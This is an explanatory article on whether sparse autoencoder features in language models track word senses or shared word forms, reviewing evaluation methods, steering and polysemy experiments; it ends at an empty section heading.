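# Do sparse autoencoder features track meanings or words? Checking features for shared word form before evaluation and steering

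## Sparse autoencoders, features and word senses

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It breaks that activity into a large set of units called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name. To name a feature, they usually start from the passages that activate it most strongly.

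Suppose the twenty passages that activate a feature most strongly all contain the word "bank", and most are about loans and deposits. The feature may track finance, or it may track the word "bank" and respond just as strongly to a river bank. The passages fit both readings. Only text that has the word or the financial meaning, but not both, could distinguish them, such as a sentence about a lender that never uses "bank" or one about a riverside that does.

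*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) argues that standard measurements miss this difference. When a unit fires for both senses of "bank", researchers tend to conclude that it holds two unrelated concepts, although it may only be responding to the shared word.

### Tokens and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, pieces drawn from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses, has 50,257 of them. Most common English words are single tokens, but capitalization or a leading space changes the token, so "Bank", "bank" and "bank" with a space in front are three different tokens. Rarer words break into several tokens. For example, GPT-2 has one token for "Carol" but splits "Carole" into "Car" and "ole", as Bloom and Lin note in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (2024).

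The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2). Each layer then adds updates to that vector. Some updates come from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The rest come from the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately and whose individual units are the model's neurons. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation vector. Most of the SAEs discussed here take these vectors as input, though researchers also train SAEs on the outputs of attention or the MLP.

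A language model starts with the same vector for "bank" in every sentence, apart from information about the word's position. Attention layers then add the context needed to distinguish a lender from a riverside. In GPT-style models, attention at each word uses only that word and earlier ones. In "the bank of the river", the vector at "bank" therefore contains nothing from "river", so a feature computed from that vector cannot use "river" to identify the meaning.

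### Superposition

Interpreting neurons directly, without an SAE, is difficult because many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit like this is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to one concept is called monosemantic.

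The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how this could work. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. A model can therefore give each concept its own direction, with some interference because an active concept makes others look slightly active too. This interference stays low as long as each concept is rare, because rare concepts are seldom active at the same time.

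Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues noted that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

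If concepts are directions that cut across many neurons, finding them means recovering a long list of concept strengths from a shorter list of neuron activations. This becomes feasible if almost all the strengths are zero. Bricken and colleagues proposed the SAE as a practical way to do this and tried it on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, extracting between 512 and 131,072 features.

A unit can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on the first input, the model predicts that input's next token correctly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the remaining three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on the first two inputs, the model always splits its probability between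 two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition. A shared word is another possible cause, and Ait Hou and Hwa set out to measure it.

### What an SAE computes

Write $\mathbf{x}$ for an activation vector. The SAE first encodes it as a longer list of feature activations, then decodes that list into an approximation of the original:

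$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$. The SAE's dictionary consists of $M$ features, many more than $\mathbf{x}$ has dimensions. The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this token. The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the feature's decoder direction, which the feature adds to the rebuilt activation when it fires. The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero.

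The standard training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which are never negative, and it pushes the SAE to use few features. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. The SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to match. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at one. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same encoder, decoder and loss.

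The method also scales to large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. However, about 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

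This loss is low when an SAE rebuilds the activation vector accurately from few active units, and it has no term for meaning. If the vectors at "bank" share a component whether the word means a riverbank or a financial institution, a feature for the word itself would be an efficient way to rebuild that component, and the loss would not penalize it.

SAE designs differ mainly in $\sigma$, which determines when a feature fires. The original choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Small positive values remain, so a feature can fire weakly where its concept is absent. Lowering all values before applying ReLU removes these false activations but also makes the real ones too small.

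*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead used TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and zeroes the others. Because TopK fixes the number of active features, the loss needs no sparsity penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which give each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$, set values below it to zero and leave values above it unchanged. Their sparsity penalty depends only on the number of active features, so it doesn't shrink the activations that remain.

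TopK and JumpReLU SAEs tend to produce more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than an earlier design, the Gated SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that these dense features were harder to interpret but made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000 features.

### Reading a feature

Anyone who wants to know what a feature does will probably start with its dashboard. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts dashboards for features from many models. A typical dashboard shows the feature's top-activating examples, with the tokens that activate it highlighted; a short label; the feature's firing rate, which is the share of tokens on which it is active; and the tokens it promotes or suppresses in the model's output.

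A feature labeled "documentation links and related topics" on Neuronpedia fires on 0.006% of tokens. It promotes "Introduction", "Concepts", "Installation" and the Chinese word for "concept", but "documentation" itself is among the tokens it suppresses most. The text a feature responds to can be quite different from the text it makes the model more likely to write.

The label normally comes from a language model that has read some of the examples, a procedure known as auto-interpretation. A separate step scores how well the label predicts where the feature fires. If every example in the "bank" case is about money, the examples don't show whether the feature tracks the word or its financial sense, and the labelling model, like a human reader, could easily label it "banking and finance".

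The examples also cover only a feature's strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues studied a feature for which these were nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker activations included other bridges and tourist attractions. That feature also fired on pictures of the bridge, and many other features in the same SAEs responded to one concept across several languages. Spelling can't explain a response to a picture, so at least some features track something broader than a word form.

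The lists of promoted and suppressed tokens come from the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from inside the model by the unembedding matrix. This matrix normally turns the final activation vector into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. Applying the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction gives the feature's direct effect on each token's score. Bloom and Lin caution that this leaves out anything later layers do with that direction.

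### Steering

Researchers also use features to change what a model writes. The common method is to add a multiple of the decoder direction to the activation vector while the model runs:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + c \cdot \mathbf{d}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's activation vector at some layer and token, $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's decoder direction, usually scaled to length one, $c$ is a number that sets the strength, and $\mathbf{h}'$ is the vector that the rest of the model receives. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which applies this equation to the Qwen models, describes positive values of $c$ as amplifying the feature and negative values as suppressing it. Suppressing a feature this way differs from switching it off, because a negative $c$ pushes the activation in the direction opposite to $\mathbf{d}$ even on tokens where the feature was already inactive.

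The size of $c$ means little by itself, because the length of activation vectors varies widely between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average lengths of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model, so it tests strengths up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively.

The equation uses only the decoder direction, whereas the top-activating examples show what activates the feature, which depends on the encoder. Someone who picks the "bank" feature to make a model talk about finance therefore assumes both that the feature responds to finance rather than to the word, and that its decoder direction pushes the output toward finance. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the second assumption often fails, for reasons discussed with the evidence on choosing features.

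### Words, lemmas and senses

"Polysemantic" resembles "polysemous", the linguistics term for a word with several meanings. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them in a footnote, which applies polysemantic and monosemantic to a model's activations, and polysemous and monosemous to words. "Bank" is polysemous regardless of how a model represents it. A feature that fires on "bank" in both meanings looks polysemantic if we count the concepts it responds to, even though it responds consistently to one word.

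A word form is a word as written, ignoring here any differences in capitalization and spacing, so "bank" and "Bank" are the same form even though they are different tokens. A study can choose whether to group inflected forms such as "banks" with them, but it must say which it does. A lemma is the dictionary headword that covers all of a word's inflections. The forms of a lemma usually look alike, but "went" belongs to the lemma "go" and shares no spelling with it. Two sentences can therefore share a lemma without sharing a word form.

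A sense is one of the meanings a word can have in context. Linguists distinguish homonyms, which are unrelated words that look the same, from single words with related senses. The "bank" of a river and the "bank" that holds money are homonyms, while "space" is a single word with related senses. Minegishi and colleagues give examples that treat the "space" where astronauts walk and the "space" between someone's teeth as different meanings, but treat an open "space" in the jungle and the one between the teeth as the same meaning. Someone else could reasonably group these uses differently.

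How closely a word's senses are related affects how much a test can prove. If a feature fires equally on financial banks and river banks, it is probably tracking the word form, because the two senses share almost no meaning. If a feature fires equally on outer space and on a gap between teeth, it might be tracking the word "space" or a general notion of empty extent that both senses share.

Tests of this kind need sentences in which people have already marked the meanings, and three collections supply most of them:

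- SemCor has 37,176 sentences, drawn from a corpus of 1960s American English, with words tagged by hand with senses from WordNet, a lexical database.
- Word-in-Context (WiC) consists of pairs of sentences that share a target word, each with a label for whether the word means the same thing in both.
- CoarseWSD-20 covers 20 nouns with several meanings, in Wikipedia sentences labelled by sense.

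## Where evaluation assumes one concept per feature

The usual evaluation of an SAE makes almost no use of sentences with hand-labelled senses. Researchers first check how accurately the SAE rebuilds activations and how few features it uses. They then run auto-interpretation on a sample of features and average the label scores. They don't count the concepts each feature responds to at any step, so a feature for the word "bank" can do well on every measure.

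### Reconstruction and sparsity

Besides the reconstruction error that training reduces, researchers often report loss recovered. To compute it, they feed the rebuilt vectors back into the language model and measure how much worse its predictions become. The score is 100% if the predictions are as good as before and 0% if they are as bad as when zeros replace the activations. The 4,096-feature dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely recovered 79% of the MLP layer's contribution by this measure. For sparsity, researchers usually report the average number of features active on a token.

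Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that such numbers describe a whole dictionary, while responding to one concept is a property of a single feature. The link between the two rests on experience. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low training loss tended to have interpretable features, so they used the loss as "a useful proxy". They also listed the lack of a ground truth to optimize as a limitation of their work. Bricken and colleagues had earlier looked for a single number based on information theory, but it didn't match their impressions of which features made sense, so they instead used a combination of reconstruction loss, firing rates, toy models and reading features by hand.

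The proxy can also be misleading, because SAEs that rebuild activations better can have features whose labels work worse. Zhang and Wang compared loss recovered with label scores across 246 SAEs from SAEBench, a public benchmark, and found a rank correlation of −0.66. Among the smallest dictionaries, with 4,096 features each, the correlation was −0.88.

### Writing the label

Much of the later work on automatic labels builds on a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2023. According to Zhang and Wang, GPT-4 received the five 64-token excerpts on which a neuron fired most strongly and generated a description of what the neuron responded to. The assumption of one concept per feature first causes problems at this step, because the labelling model searches for whatever the excerpts have in common.

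The top examples used to label a feature can easily miss a word's second sense. Suppose a feature fires on every "bank" and on nothing else, 90% of the uses of "bank" in the corpus are financial, and the feature's strength doesn't depend on the sense. The top twenty examples will then all be financial about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If the labelling model is given only five examples, they will all be financial 59% of the time. More often, one or two of the twenty will be river banks, which the label may or may not reflect. If the feature fires even slightly more strongly on financial uses, river banks will be rarer among the top examples.

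Some researchers sample more widely. Bricken and colleagues showed their labelling model 49 examples per feature: ten from the top of the activation range, 24 from lower intervals, five random ones, and ten that placed the most activating tokens in other contexts. Delphi, a labelling system from the research group EleutherAI, samples evenly across the activation range because labels written from the top examples alone were too narrow. Wider sampling helps when a second sense activates the feature weakly. It helps less when a sense is rare, because that sense will make up about a tenth of the examples however the system samples the range.

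### Scoring the label

To score a label, researchers give it to a language model judge but withhold the feature's activations on the test text. Zhang and Wang describe how the three common kinds of test work.

In simulation, which OpenAI introduced, the judge predicts the activation on every token of new text as a whole number from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored at least 0.8.

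Detection is an easier task, in which the judge reads whole snippets and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the snippets are marked, and the judge decides whether those tokens activate the feature. Delphi uses both tests because they are much cheaper. Labelling and scoring 1.5 million features costs about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The combined detection and fuzzing scores correlate at 0.61 with simulation scores, so the methods only partly agree.

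All three score a label by how well it predicts activations. A wrong label can score well if the test text contains few cases where it would fail. Zhang and Wang note that Gao and colleagues criticized simulation for this, giving the example of a feature that fires on "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" would score highly because it covers every case in which the feature fires, and the test might include few ordinary uses of "stop".

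### How a feature for "bank" passes

The label "financial institutions" has a similar problem when applied to the invented feature that fires on every "bank". In this example, a researcher runs a detection test with equal numbers of positives (snippets that activate the feature) and negatives (snippets that don't), and the judge applies the label perfectly.

The judge accepts the 90% of positives about finance and rejects the 10% about rivers, so recall is 90%. If the negatives are random text, almost none mention a financial institution, and the judge correctly rejects nearly all of them. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of negatives rejected, is then about 95%, so the river sense lowers the label's score by only about five points.

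Now suppose half the negatives are hard negatives, snippets chosen because the label seems to fit them but the feature does not activate on them. In this example, they are passages about lenders and credit unions that never use the word "bank". The judge accepts all of them and rejects only the other half of the negatives, so balanced accuracy falls to 70%. The score for the label "the word 'bank'" does not change.

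| Negatives in the invented test | Score for "financial institutions" | Score for "the word 'bank'" |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 95% | 100% |
| Half random, half financial text without "bank" | 70% | 100% |
| All financial text without "bank" | 45% | 100% |

If the negative examples are random text, a researcher would probably accept either label. Many tests rely on random text, including SAEBench, which mixes snippets that activate the feature with random ones.

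Simulation and fuzzing offer some protection, because a financial excerpt contains words such as "loan" and "deposit" on which the feature does not activate. A judge that predicts activity on those words will lose points. But a judge that reads "financial institutions" literally will mark "bank" and leave "loan" unmarked, so its predictions will be correct even if the feature tracks the word rather than the meaning.

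Delphi also has a filter that, according to Zhang and Wang, separately handles features whose strongest activations fall on 20 or fewer distinct tokens. The "bank" feature would meet that condition, but so would a feature that fired only on "bank" in its financial sense, so the filter doesn't show whether a feature distinguishes the word's senses.

### What the Anthropic studies tested

Bricken and colleagues noted that top examples can mislead, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at their highest activations and show their other uses only at lower ones. One of them therefore rated 412 slices of activation range from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons.

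They tested a few features much more thoroughly. One responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, and 98% of those on which it fired most strongly. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is good evidence that the feature is specific to Arabic script and has a matching effect on the output. The other features in this group responded to Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). However, all four concepts are defined by the characters on the page, so these tests could not distinguish a feature that tracks form from one that tracks meaning.

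Their automated test came closer to detecting the "bank" problem. The judge had to predict activations on sixty snippets, twenty of which placed the feature's most activating tokens in other contexts. If some of those contexts were about riverbanks, a "finance" label on the "bank" feature would score lower. The test had no matching set of snippets that contained the concept without the token.

Bricken and colleagues also found features tied to single tokens, particularly in small dictionaries, where some fired on every instance of one token. They thought each of these was several features merged into one, because larger dictionaries split them by context. One larger dictionary had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text. They thought it natural for a model to represent the German article "die" separately from the English verb. But a split by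 context doesn't have to match a word's senses, since "the" means the same in physics as in mathematics. They also didn't claim that each feature represented only one concept, and allowed that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations".

Templeton and colleagues distinguished specificity, whether the concept is present when the feature fires, from sensitivity, whether the feature fires when the concept is present. To measure specificity, they had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features, which they chose because they were straightforward to interpret. The strong activations all fitted the labels well. The invented "bank" feature would do nearly as well on this test, since 90% of its activations are about finance.

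A word-form feature labeled "finance" would fail a test of sensitivity, because it does not fire on most text about finance. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure without bias and left most of that work for later. As a basic check, they ran the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It fired strongly on all of them, which a feature for an English word form would not have done. They also steered with selected features, and the output matched the features' labels.

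The evidence for features in general was weaker. Labels predicted the activations of 100 random features better, on average, than those of 100 random neurons, but this comparison doesn't show how many of the features track a word rather than a meaning. In another experiment, on whether rarer concepts have their own features, the team chose concepts whose names have few other common meanings. This was reasonable for that question, but it excluded words like "bank".

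### Untrained models earn similar scores

If a high label score showed that a feature captures something the language model has learned, features from an untrained model should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of public language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

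- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it stood before any training;
- a version with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance as the trained weights;
- a version randomized in the same way, except that it kept the trained vectors with which each token enters and leaves the model;
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's starting vector, so that "bank" never began with the same vector twice.

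They drew 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write labels for them, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5.

The control stayed near chance. The trained and randomized versions scored far above it and close to each other, and in the largest model their curves overlapped across the layers. In the smallest models, the randomized versions did somewhat worse. Reconstruction measures showed a broadly similar pattern. The results held when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text. In one variation, they made an SAE so small and sparse that its reconstruction was clearly worse, but its label scores hardly changed.

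The control suggests why random models score so well. A network with random weights still receives the same starting vector each time a token appears, and its layers transform that vector fairly consistently. An SAE can pick out the result as a feature, and a label that names the token will accurately predict when that feature activates. Replacing the starting vectors with fresh noise removes the consistency, and the scores fall sharply.

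Some of the published features from random models closely resemble the "bank" case. One from an untrained model fires on "trainers". Its top examples include tennis coaches, medical training devices and a pair of Asics shoes, and its label begins with "people who train others". Another fires on "papers", including abrasive papers and vehicle papers, and has a label about written documents. A third, from a model with every weight randomized, fires on "Christian" in both "Hans Christian" Andersen's name and "Christian leaders", and its label mentions religion. None of these networks had learned what the words mean, so the meanings in the labels came from the labelling model.

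Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained models from the randomized ones. They computed the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which is low when the activation falls on one token and high when it spreads over many. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. In the randomized models it was generally lower and did not rise. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone does not show that a feature tracks meaning.

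Comparing the two scores feature by feature showed a difference that an average score hides. In the randomized versions of the largest model, features that responded to more tokens tended to have labels that scored worse. The trained model also had features that responded to many tokens and still had accurate labels. Those are the best candidates for features that track something broader than a word.

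Bricken and colleagues had seen much of this in 2023, when they shuffled the weights of a one-layer model. The shuffled model's features had a higher median label score than the trained model's, because more of them responded to a single token and were therefore easy to predict. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher. Heap and colleagues cite this study as one where label scores effectively distinguished trained from random models. The human ratings and the scores for output effects fit that description, but the median score for predicting activations was higher for the shuffled model.

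These experiments show that a feature can get a good fuzzing score through token identity alone. They don't show that most features in trained models get their scores that way, and Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Entropy also can't distinguish a feature that fires on "bank" only in its financial sense from one that fires on every "bank", because both have the same low entropy. The study used only one model family, one source of text and one labelling model.

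### Averaging over features

At the end of a standard evaluation, every sampled feature counts equally towards the average. Zhang and Wang object that features differ enormously in how much they are used. They define a feature's dominance on a token as its share of all feature activation there:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_{j} |f_j(x)|}$$

Averaging this over many tokens gives the feature's mean dominance. In the SAEs they studied, which have thousands of features, the ten that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on a token, and over 30% in some SAEs. If those ten features have bad labels, an average over a random sample of features will barely change, although anyone using the SAE will encounter those ten constantly.

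Their method, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), sorts features by mean dominance into four equal groups and samples 20 from each. A language model writes a label of at most 15 words from a feature's top twenty examples, without seeing activation values. The word limit is meant to stop a label from listing several unrelated triggers. The judge then sees three new snippets, one each with high, middling and low activation, and ranks them by activation. A feature's score is the share of these rankings that are completely correct, so guessing would score about 17%.

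Zhang and Wang applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs. The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8%, and the rest averaged 64.1%. The dominant features did worse in 65% of the SAEs. The effect was small and varied by SAE design. The gap was 5.9 points in BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK. In Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, the dominant features did slightly better, but not significantly. Zhang and Wang suspect that their Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had too many features active at once for any to dominate. The average gap persisted when they compared features with similar firing rates and when they changed the labelling model and the judge.

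DAME doesn't isolate word form either. If all three snippets contain "bank" and the feature is correctly labeled "the word 'bank'", the judge has no basis for ranking them and can only guess. A low score may therefore mean that a feature mixes concepts, or that it responds to one thing with a strength the label can't predict. A separate experiment with artificial activations built from 128 known concepts supports the first explanation. It used no judge, and dominant features matched a single concept less cleanly in 71 of 105 SAEs.

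Dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of features averaged 1.64 times as many redundant partners as active features overall.

In one such pair of redundant features, from an SAE trained on a Pythia model, one fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In the test text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations changed its output in nearly the same way. Labels based on what activates these features would make their effects seem more different than they are.

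### What a label score is evidence for

Defenders of automatic labelling can reply, as Zhang and Wang do, that its scores were only meant as evidence about a label. On this view, the relevant measure is how much better the judge predicts a feature with the label than with an uninformative baseline. A positive difference shows that the label captures something about when the feature fires. It is "neither a logical consequence nor a sufficient proof" of one concept per feature, because the comparison does not count concepts. A feature with five unrelated triggers could score perfectly if its label listed all five.

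The reply is right about the method, and it fits the "bank" feature well. "The word 'bank'" is an accurate label, and its high score is justified. Researchers go wrong when they treat a high average score as a sign that a dictionary has separated a model's concepts, or when they read "financial institutions" as the name of a concept they can steer with (steering can fail for other reasons too). Hard negatives would make the scores much better evidence, because they include the cases where the competing labels give different predictions. PS-Eval, which Minegishi and colleagues built from pairs of sentences sharing a word, instead tests whether features distinguish the word's senses.

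## How much activation overlap comes from sharing a word

Ait Hou and Hwa used sentences that share a word to study a language model's own neurons, without training an SAE. They wanted to find out whether the same neurons fire in two different contexts because the contexts share a meaning or only because they share a word.

### Four kinds of sentence pair

They sorted pairs of sentences by whether the target words match and whether their senses match. The table illustrates the four groups with the word "plant".

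| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | Same-sense pairs: "plant" (greenery) and "plant" (greenery) | Polysemy pairs: "plant" (greenery) and "plant" (factory) |
| Different word | Synonym pairs: "plant" (greenery) and "flora" | Unrelated pairs: "plant" (greenery) and "letter" |

Same-sense pairs should overlap the most and unrelated pairs the least. If polysemy pairs overlap more than synonym pairs, then sharing a word contributes more to overlap than sharing a meaning.

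Ait Hou and Hwa took their sentences from SemCor, starting with 494 nouns and verbs that had at least two senses with eight or more sentences each. They dropped 31 very common verbs, such as "get" and "take", whose listed senses often differ in grammar rather than meaning. They also removed duplicate sentences and fragments. This left 407 words, with about ten sentences per sense. They required each word's two senses to have a Wu-Palmer similarity below 0.50. This score is higher for senses closer together in WordNet's hierarchy, and it averaged 0.16 for the chosen pairs.

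They ran the sentences through nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Seven were GPT-style models, from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA-2 families. The other two, BERT and ELECTRA, use the words on both sides of the target. In each layer, Ait Hou and Hwa recorded the activations of all the MLP neurons at the target word's last token, then compared the two sentences in three ways:

- Cosine similarity compares the overall patterns of activation.
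- Jaccard overlap is the number of neurons active in both sentences, divided by the number active in at least one. A neuron counts as active if its absolute activation is above the sentence's median. Half the neurons are therefore always active, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about one third.
- Magnitude divergence is the average difference in activation among the neurons active in both sentences, so a lower value means more overlap.

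On all three measures, same-sense pairs overlapped most, followed by polysemy pairs, synonym pairs and unrelated pairs. Polysemy pairs overlapped significantly more than synonym pairs in all nine models. The order was the same for attention outputs, which matters for SAEs trained on the residual stream.

Parts of the design probably exaggerate the effect of sharing a word. Synonyms rarely have exactly the same meaning. Polysemy pairs may share some meaning as well as a word, especially among verbs, which make up 62% of the list. WordNet divides verbs among many shallow hierarchies, so two related verb senses can get a low similarity score. Varying the cut-off from 0.35 to 0.65 did not change the order, but this doesn't solve the problem if the score itself misses the relation.

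Inflection may have the opposite effect. Ait Hou and Hwa grouped sentences by lemma and don't mention separating inflected forms, so "plant" in one sentence may be paired with "plants" in another, which shares only part of its form.

### The lexical contribution ratio

To put a number on the difference, Ait Hou and Hwa defined the lexical contribution ratio. With $S$ for the average similarity of each group of pairs, it is

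$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{S_{\text{polysemy}} - S_{\text{synonym}}}{S_{\text{same-sense}} - S_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

Suppose the average similarities are 0.50 for same-sense pairs, 0.40 for polysemy pairs, 0.20 for synonym pairs and 0.10 for unrelated pairs. The ratio is then (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.50 − 0.10), or 0.5.

It would be easy to conclude that the word accounts for half the overlap, but in this example it accounts for three quarters. Compared with unrelated pairs, sharing a word adds 0.30 and sharing a sense adds 0.10. If we call these amounts $w$ and $s$, and if they simply add up when a pair shares both, then

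$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{w - s}{w + s}, \qquad \frac{w}{w + s} = \frac{1 + R_{\text{lex}}}{2}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the word accounts for all of the added overlap, and −1 means that the sense does. At zero, each accounts for half, so even a model with a ratio of zero would have a large word effect.

The two effects don't have to add up exactly. Ait Hou and Hwa found a discrepancy below 0.04 in every model and treated it as small. That is reasonable for GPT-2, where polysemy pairs exceeded synonym pairs by 0.119 in one of their experiments. But in LLaMA-2-70B, polysemy pairs averaged 0.117 and synonym pairs 0.076, a gap of 0.041. A discrepancy close to 0.04 would make the split between word and sense quite uncertain there.

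Only 251 of the 407 words had a usable synonym in SemCor. To check that these words were typical, Ait Hou and Hwa compared them with the other 156 on the gap in overlap between same-sense and polysemy pairs, and found no significant difference. But both kinds of pair share a word, so this gap measures the effect of sharing a sense, and the check doesn't show that the effect of sharing a word is similar in the two sets.

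A version of the ratio that needs no synonyms is better evidence:

$$R_{\text{lex}}^{\text{no-syn}} = \frac{S_{\text{polysemy}} - S_{\text{unrelated}}}{S_{\text{same-sense}} - S_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

Ait Hou and Hwa computed this for all 407 words, and it changed across layers in much the same way as the original ratio. It is also easier to interpret, because it equals the word's share if the effects are additive. In the invented example it is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%.

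### How the ratio changes with depth

In GPT-2, $R_{\text{lex}}$ fell from 0.74 in the first layer (layer 0) to 0.29 in the last. If the effects are additive, sharing a word accounted for about 87% of the added overlap in the first layer and about 65% in the last. In LLaMA-2-70B, $R_{\text{lex}}$ averaged 0.45 across the 80 layers, which under the same assumption is a share of a little under three quarters. The 95% confidence interval for $R_{\text{lex}}$ stayed above zero at every layer of every model.

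The table gives the ratio for the six models with detailed figures, at several depths and in their token embeddings (the tokens' starting vectors).

| Model | Token embeddings | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Lowest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
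| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The decline was uneven. ELECTRA reached its minimum of 0.25 at layer 6 and then rose to 0.54 in its last layer. LLaMA-2-13B fell to 0.26 at layer 10, rose to 0.48 at layer 20 and fell again.

Some of the overlap in GPT-style models is unavoidable, because they can't use later words to identify the sense of "plant". BERT and ELECTRA can, but their lowest ratios were still above zero, so the missing later context can't explain all of the overlap.

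SemCor's text dates from the 1960s, so Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the experiment on Wikipedia sentences for the 20 nouns in CoarseWSD-20. In GPT-2, BERT and Pythia-1B, polysemy pairs again overlapped significantly more than synonym pairs at every layer. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.57. They describe this as closely matching the SemCor result, but 0.57 is nearly twice the final SemCor value.

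Synonyms used in the wrong sense may explain part of that difference. CoarseWSD-20 labels senses only for its 20 nouns, so the synonyms' senses were probably not checked. A synonym in the wrong sense would make a synonym pair look more like an unrelated pair and raise the ratio. In some late layers, synonym pairs and unrelated pairs had nearly the same similarity. The Wikipedia check supports the order of polysemy and synonym pairs, but the size of the ratio is less certain.

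### The comparison with token embeddings

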